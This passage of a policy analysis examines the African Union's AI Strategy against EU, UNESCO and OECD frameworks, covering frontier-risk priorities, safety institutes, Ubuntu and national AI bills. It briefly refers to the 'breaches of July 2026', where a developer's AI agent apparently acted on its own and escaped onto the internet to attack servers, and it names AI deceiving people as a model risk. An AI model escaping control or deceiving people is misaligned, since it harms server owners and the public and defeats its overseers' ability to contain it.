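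Even a working Ethics Board would have no power over frontier developers. A hospital's research ethics committee has power because a law or a funder requires its approval. Nothing requires a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou to apply to an African board before training a model, and the board could not demand documents, inspect the model, delay its release or fine the laboratory. The board could more easily influence African research groups, especially if they wanted African Union money, but hardly any of them have the computing power to train a large-scale system.

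Only member states could give the board binding powers. They could sign a treaty, or each could pass a law requiring the board's review before a public body buys a large AI system. Africa has 1.46 billion people, so a common rule would give developers some reason to comply, and much more than a rule in a single small country would. Until then, the board could publish opinions for ministries to use when negotiating contracts.

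### Human control in the Recommendation and the Principles

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it has no separate provisions for general-purpose models. Under its most relevant rule, people may choose to hand over control to an AI system in limited contexts, but a person or an existing legal entity must always remain responsible for what the system does. Under this rule, a developer could not excuse itself for the breaches of July 2026 by pointing out that its agent had acted alone. The victims could rely on the rule only where a government had written it into law.

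In its 2024 revision, after the spread of generative AI, the OECD added wording on overriding, repairing or switching off harmful systems. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. The Principles do not address this difference.

The OECD has also run a reporting framework for developers of advanced AI since February 2025. The framework follows the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Companies answer questions on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD does not audit the answers or penalise companies that do not take part. African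 ministries can still use the framework as a free source of information about suppliers that they could not compel to answer.

### Which dangers should come first in Africa

African researchers disagree about how much attention frontier risks deserve. Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do (such as deceiving people or helping to build a weapon), from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scores that shut out informal workers, welfare systems that allow no appeal, and medical translation in languages that nobody tested. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". As with the Nigerian bank messages, standard safety tests rarely cover such cases.

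The political harms that Segun and colleagues collect also involve ordinary AI tools. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. In Uganda, police credited facial recognition with the arrest of more than 836 suspects, while activists feared its use against the opposition. The evidence on health disinformation is weaker. False rumours about Ebola and COVID-19 led people to refuse treatment or attack health workers, but these outbreaks came before generative AI was in wide use, so they show how much damage disinformation can do in Africa but not how much AI adds to it.

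Segun and colleagues argue that frontier AI risks are universal, though unevenly distributed, and that Africa has had little influence over the rules meant to contain them. Only 26.8% of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Their plan for African action on these risks includes an African AI safety institute, public education, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

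*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier models could cause disasters in Africa that Western tests would miss. The paper counts a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs a country 5% of its GDP. For Rwanda, whose GDP is about $14 billion, 5% would be $700 million. A loss of that size would fall below the $1 billion threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI and far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's safety framework, so a company could apply its thresholds correctly and still overlook a national catastrophe.

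Ireri and colleagues think the danger comes from combining a model with fragile surroundings. In a hypothetical case, an AI system that mismanages a power grid might cause a few hours of inconvenience where hospitals have reliable generators and many deaths where they do not. They want evaluators to look for cases in which AI greatly magnifies an existing danger and the harm comes too fast for a government to respond. They think unfamiliar African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to produce uniquely African forms of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. African tests would therefore be useful to developers as well. They argue for running such tests but present no results from them.

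The evidence for everyday harms is stronger, because they are already happening. But the breaches of July 2026 make it hard to treat frontier risks as remote. An agent that escapes onto the internet can attack a server in Nairobi as easily as one in Paris, and no African Union body could compel the developer to say whether this had happened. The two priorities also compete less than they appear to in the debate. A team that can check whether a model translates medical advice correctly into Hausa could also check whether it gives dangerous instructions when asked in Hausa. It makes sense to check the translation first, since that needs only ordinary access to the model and helps patients now.

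### African participation in international safety work

Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, though it had no institute of its own. The government institutes in this network test frontier models, often before release, through voluntary agreements with developers. Kenya's communications regulator has since set up a sandbox for new AI applications. Orembo considers this a good start but thinks the country still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

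In August 2025 no African state had a dedicated AI safety institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the University of Cape Town's summary of the paper by Segun and colleagues, names only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as showing meaningful activity. Universities and independent groups have moved faster than governments. By February 2026 the University of Cape Town housed an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, and several of its researchers worked on the paper by Ireri and colleagues with the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. Neither organisation has a regulator's power to demand access to a model.

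Orembo favours a single regional institute because few African countries could staff their own. The UN offers another route. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance asked that the UN's scientific panel gather evidence region by region, including on safety and testing. That would put African evidence before every government, but the panel could only report its findings. An African institute would still need the developer's consent to test a frontier model before its release.

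## Whether the Strategy is a distinctly African approach

In her foreword to the Strategy, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, calls its approach "Africa-centric, development-oriented and inclusive". The executive summary uses the same phrase but replaces "Africa-centric" with "people-centric", while the vision statement refers to "African-centric AI".

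Under the Strategy's "Local First" principle, AI in Africa should above all address African problems with African solutions and develop local talent. The African Union says everyone who develops or uses AI there should respect the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. It also promises support for African languages, warns of threats to indigenous knowledge and appeals to values such as Ubuntu, a southern African idea that a person is a person through relations with others. It wants most of the money to come from African governments and companies, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities".

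"Africa-centric" could mean that the Strategy serves African priorities, that it rests on African values, or that Africans wrote it. The Strategy might well be Africa-centric in one of these senses but not in another.

### African priorities

Much of the Strategy concerns problems that the Act, the Recommendation and the Principles treat lightly or not at all. The African Union wants member states to share data and computing power that few could afford alone, and to align their tax and intellectual property rules so that a start-up in one country can sell across the continent. It also wants training for school dropouts and unemployed graduates, policies to keep AI specialists from emigrating, and AI tools that would let people who cannot read use public services. The Act has no such measures because it regulates products. Its closest provision requires developers of high-risk systems to use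 data suited to the place where people will use the system, so a Lagos firm selling a credit-scoring system to a Lisbon bank would need data on Portuguese borrowers.

The Strategy's headings are less distinctive than these details. By the African Union's count, 67 countries developed national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and most concentrated on private companies, competitiveness, research and skills, all of which the Strategy also covers. The OECD's five recommendations to governments concern research investment, the wider conditions for AI, governance, skills and international cooperation, and most of the Strategy's fifteen action areas would fit under them.

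UNESCO's Recommendation also overlaps with the Strategy on culture. It asks governments to use AI to preserve indigenous languages and knowledge, and to examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect endangered languages. But the Strategy gives African languages more practical attention, recommending investment in language technology and the digitisation of languages with little online text. Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) argue in *TWAILing AI Governance* that this matters because English-language models, trained largely on data about the world's powerful countries, misrepresent everyone else in a way that mirrors colonial rule.

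The Strategy does less to protect indigenous knowledge. Despite the warning about misappropriation, the African Union's recommendations cover heritage and languages but not the knowledge itself. If a company trained a medical chatbot on remedies passed down by a community's healers, the Strategy would give the healers no rules on consent, payment or removal.

The wish for African investment also conflicts with the rest of the plan. The African Union concedes that Africa's private sector invests very little in AI, and it asks foreign governments, companies and foundations to help pay for the Strategy. It also wants help from the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which Canadian and Swedish development agencies support. Foreign money remains important two years later. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes China and the United States competing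 for influence while development agencies invest heavily in African AI research and digital governance. *Who governs Africa's algorithms?* (Africa Confidential, 2026) reports that the Gulf states are also buying influence through data centres and other AI infrastructure.

### African values

The Strategy mentions Ubuntu twice. The executive summary gives it as an example of the African values that AI ethics should respect. A table that matches AI to Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan, lists it with folklore, languages, film and music. Ubuntu is not one of the Strategy's guiding principles, and no recommendation depends on it.

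The African Union's explanation of Ubuntu as a value that "respects collective community over individuality" is also questionable. If people become persons through their relations with others, the community and the individual need each other, and neither obviously comes first. A government that wanted facial recognition on every street could cite the African Union's wording against a resident who objected, even though the same action area includes a promise to respect human rights.

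UNESCO's member states developed the idea further in 2021. Under the heading of peaceful, just and interconnected societies, the Recommendation states that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when all its parts can thrive. Some readers call this its Ubuntu paragraph, although the word does not appear there. The passage extends the bond to other living things and the natural environment. It also states that AI systems should not segregate people, set groups against one another or undermine anyone's freedom to make decisions. The global Recommendation therefore gives a fuller account of human interconnectedness than the African Strategy does, and it also protects the individual.

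A rule that depended on Ubuntu might be quite different from anything in the Strategy. In the Lagos credit score case, for example, it could require the lender to consider how refusals affect traders' families and savings groups, and it could let a market association complain on behalf of its members.

The writer Nanjala Nyabola criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu, according to a summary of her article in Yilma and Wodajo's introduction to a journal's special section on African AI governance. She calls for closer engagement with African thinking about personhood, relationships and dependence on the environment, and for attention to inequalities within Africa, especially those women face. She still considers the Strategy's ethical demand a step in the right direction. Both judgements fit the Strategy's text, because its commitments to dignity, inclusion and the natural environment are compatible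 with an ethics of relationships, but the African Union does not derive them from one.

The African Charter offers a firmer foundation than Ubuntu. It is a treaty that every African Union member except Morocco has ratified. It protects the rights of peoples as well as individuals, including a right to development that states have a duty to secure. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the treaty, adopted a resolution calling on governments to keep AI compatible with the Charter and under human control, which the Commission wanted codified as a human rights principle. The Strategy cites both the Charter and the resolution, but it never uses the right to development to support its requests for computing power or language data. It could have used that right to present some of its development proposals as ways to meet an existing legal duty.

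*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a study for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, finds that the African Union asserts African values more strongly across its wider output. It covers 99 of the Union's policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and concludes that they consistently reject imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry". But most of the 99 are general digital policies or communiqués, which are better evidence of how the Union wants to be seen than of where its ideas come from. According to Turobov, the Union proposed a Pan-African Charter on Ethical AI in 2018, yet the 2024 Strategy still listed ethics guidelines adapted to Africa as something to be written.

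The African Union has taken some more definite positions outside the Strategy. Turobov reports that in 2024 the Union called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, after noting that armed groups on the continent were already acquiring such systems. The Strategy only describes these weapons as a risk that needs attention.

### African authorship

The Strategy is mostly African work, judging only by the people named in its acknowledgements. These include about 45 contributors besides the officials who led the work. Most represented African Union bodies, regional economic communities or other African organisations, and eleven belonged to the Union's working group on AI. Five came from UNESCO and two from the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Three experts, Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, are listed without an affiliation. Nobody on the list represented the OECD.

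UNESCO's role was larger than its five names suggest. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credit UNESCO with "Technical and Financial support", while the final version mentions only technical support. The May draft already had a section on information integrity and media literacy, but its executive summary did not list the topic among the action areas. By July it was one of the fifteen. The section summarises a UNESCO policy brief at length, and recommends a UNESCO course for officials and the completion by the African Union of a media literacy framework that UNESCO was helping to prepare. None of this proves that UNESCO imposed its agenda, since African governments may have wanted the same things, but UNESCO did pay for some of the drafting of a strategy that used its own Recommendation as a reference.

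The evidence of the OECD's influence is weaker. The OECD describes its March 2024 dialogue with the drafters as a timely chance to share information and best practices that could inform the Strategy. Yilma and Wodajo treat this as support for their view that the text follows Western organisations. The OECD's account shows that the drafters heard its ideas shortly before they finished writing, but not which ones they adopted.

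The public had less opportunity to shape the text. The African Union's online consultations, held a month before the May draft, covered four broad topics: the benefits of AI, its risks and ethics, Africa's capabilities, and cooperation. Yilma and Wodajo call the process opaque and rushed, and doubt that 55 countries can form a common vision without a more careful and participatory process. The African Union sets a similar standard for its members, whose national strategies should follow open public consultations with companies, academics and civil society.

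### How much the Strategy borrows

Yilma and Wodajo find that much of the Strategy follows concepts and principles from Western intergovernmental organisations. They also argue that, because the Strategy offers no clear vision of its own, African governments will look abroad for models, as they did with data protection. Their strongest example is a passage on best practices "both within the region and globally", which names three laws, none of them African: the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation. The Canadian text was a bill that never became law, and the United Kingdom had no such regulation.

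The African Union also promises to develop model AI laws that governments could adapt to their own needs. A good model law would address much of this criticism, but the Union does not appear to have published one as of December 2026.

Jake Effoduh, a legal scholar who also contributed to the special section, calls the wider pattern "normative mimicry". As Yilma and Wodajo summarise his article, African governments and regional bodies depend on foreign institutions, have limited freedom to make their own policy, and end up copying others' norms. Effoduh wants them to draw on Africa's own legal traditions, history and political priorities, with more public participation. The African civic technology organisation Pollicy (2025) attributes the similarity of national AI strategies partly to the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to become standards for companies and governments elsewhere.

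In another article in the special section, George Ogoh, Damian Eke and Bernd Stahl compare policy documents from six North African countries. They find growing alignment with Europe and North America, and a mismatch between the national documents and the African Union's Africa-centric approach. Their result suggests that mimicry may be more common in national policies than in the Strategy.

A statistical comparison appears to support the critics. Silva (2024), in *Decoding Global AI Governance*, collected 1,065 laws, bills and strategies from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union. Software converted each document into a list of numbers representing its words and their meanings. Silva then calculated cosine similarity, which measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. These are some of the scores for similarity with the EU's documents:

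| Compared with the EU | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 88% |
| African Union | 87% |
| Canada | 87% |
| Nigeria | 85% |
| Kenya | 85% |
| China | 85% |
| United States | 81% |
| Australia | 74% |

Silva interprets the African scores as a sign of significant EU influence. But two documents can also score highly because they discuss the same subject in the same official language, so the African Union's 87% is not the share of its text copied from the EU. China's score equals Nigeria's and Kenya's, and Singapore, which relies mainly on voluntary guidance, has the highest score in the table. The method therefore cannot distinguish copying a law from sharing its vocabulary. Silva also does not identify the African Union text behind the score or report how closely it resembles the UNESCO and OECD documents, which are more likely sources.

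Silva also reports "decolonial dissent" in Africa, meaning resistance to rules that extend the power of former colonisers and other rich countries. *Critically Comparing Global AI Regulations*, a later paper by Silva, Kilhoffer and colleagues (2025), repeats that finding and also reports similarities in rhetoric and substance across nations. These findings are compatible because a government can use familiar terms to argue against the countries that coined them.

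The best defence of the African Union is Spiniello's (2026) argument, in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, that it can influence global rules without having a law that others copy. Spiniello starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three digital powers: the United States with its companies, China with its state-directed industry, and the EU with its regulation. Spiniello accepts that this account explains why decisions in Washington, Beijing and Brussels affect other countries, but objects that it treats those countries mainly as recipients of foreign rules, platforms and equipment, and so overlooks their own priorities. Spiniello reads the Strategy, together with the Malabo Convention and the African Union's policies on data and free expression, as a means of agreeing on shared positions before international negotiations reach their final stages.

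That is a fairer test for a text written partly for negotiations, but the early results are modest. Yilma and Wodajo see hardly any room for African cultures, beliefs and values in the Global Digital Compact, which covered AI as only one of many subjects. The UN scientific panel and global dialogue that came out of the Compact give African governments a place to press their priorities, but it is too early to tell how much they will gain.

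Borrowing can also be sensible, because whether a borrowed rule works depends more on its fit with local institutions than on its origin. A government that adopts the EU's idea of risk levels can still decide for itself which uses are dangerous, and an ethical impact assessment does not become less useful in Dakar because UNESCO designed it in Paris.

### What national bills borrow

If the critics are right, African AI bills should resemble the Act. The proposals in four countries vary more than that.

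| Country | Main design | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Bans on certain systems, rules based on risk, criminal penalties | The Act |
| Kenya | A national society for AI and robotics, with licensing | Regulation of a profession |
| Morocco | A new regulatory agency | Unclear from this feature alone |
| Nigeria (the bill to control AI use) | Ethical principles, general risk assessment, penalties | Lists of principles such as the OECD's, with penalties added |

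According to Yilma and Wodajo, Ethiopia's AI Institute was still finalising its draft in 2025. Okolo and Raji described the Kenyan and Nigerian bills, both from 2023, as still pending in January 2026. The Kenyan bill sets out five principles, including public good, human safety and diversity. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji consider its approach narrow and its enforcement weak. Nigeria's bill to control AI use protects human rights, privacy and fairness but, unlike the OECD Principles, has no provisions on inclusive growth or sustainability. This gap is surprising, since the African Union would put development first there.

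The Kenyan and Nigerian bills came before the Strategy, so they cannot show whether governments follow it. Ethiopia's 2025 draft is a better test. Its drafters chose the EU's design, as Yilma and Wodajo would expect, perhaps because the Strategy recommends risk-based rules without explaining how to write them.

Rules modelled on the EU AI Act may not cover the harms that matter most in Ethiopia. In another study in the special section, Felicity Mulford, Nuhu Ibrahim and Riza Batista-Navarro tested how well AI detects hate speech in the country and found that large language models have serious limits in languages with little data. They conclude that Ethiopia's 2024 AI policy leaves users exposed to online harm, and recommend stronger provisions on local languages, misuse of AI and hate speech. A list of banned and high-risk systems would not by itself include any of these provisions.

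The draft also differs from the EU on who enforces the rules. It gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which under a 2022 regulation also develops and sells AI products, writes AI policy and helps the police with crimes involving AI. A private company's regulator could therefore also be its competitor. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, and the African Union likewise recommends independent bodies to oversee AI. Ethiopia could correct this by following either text.
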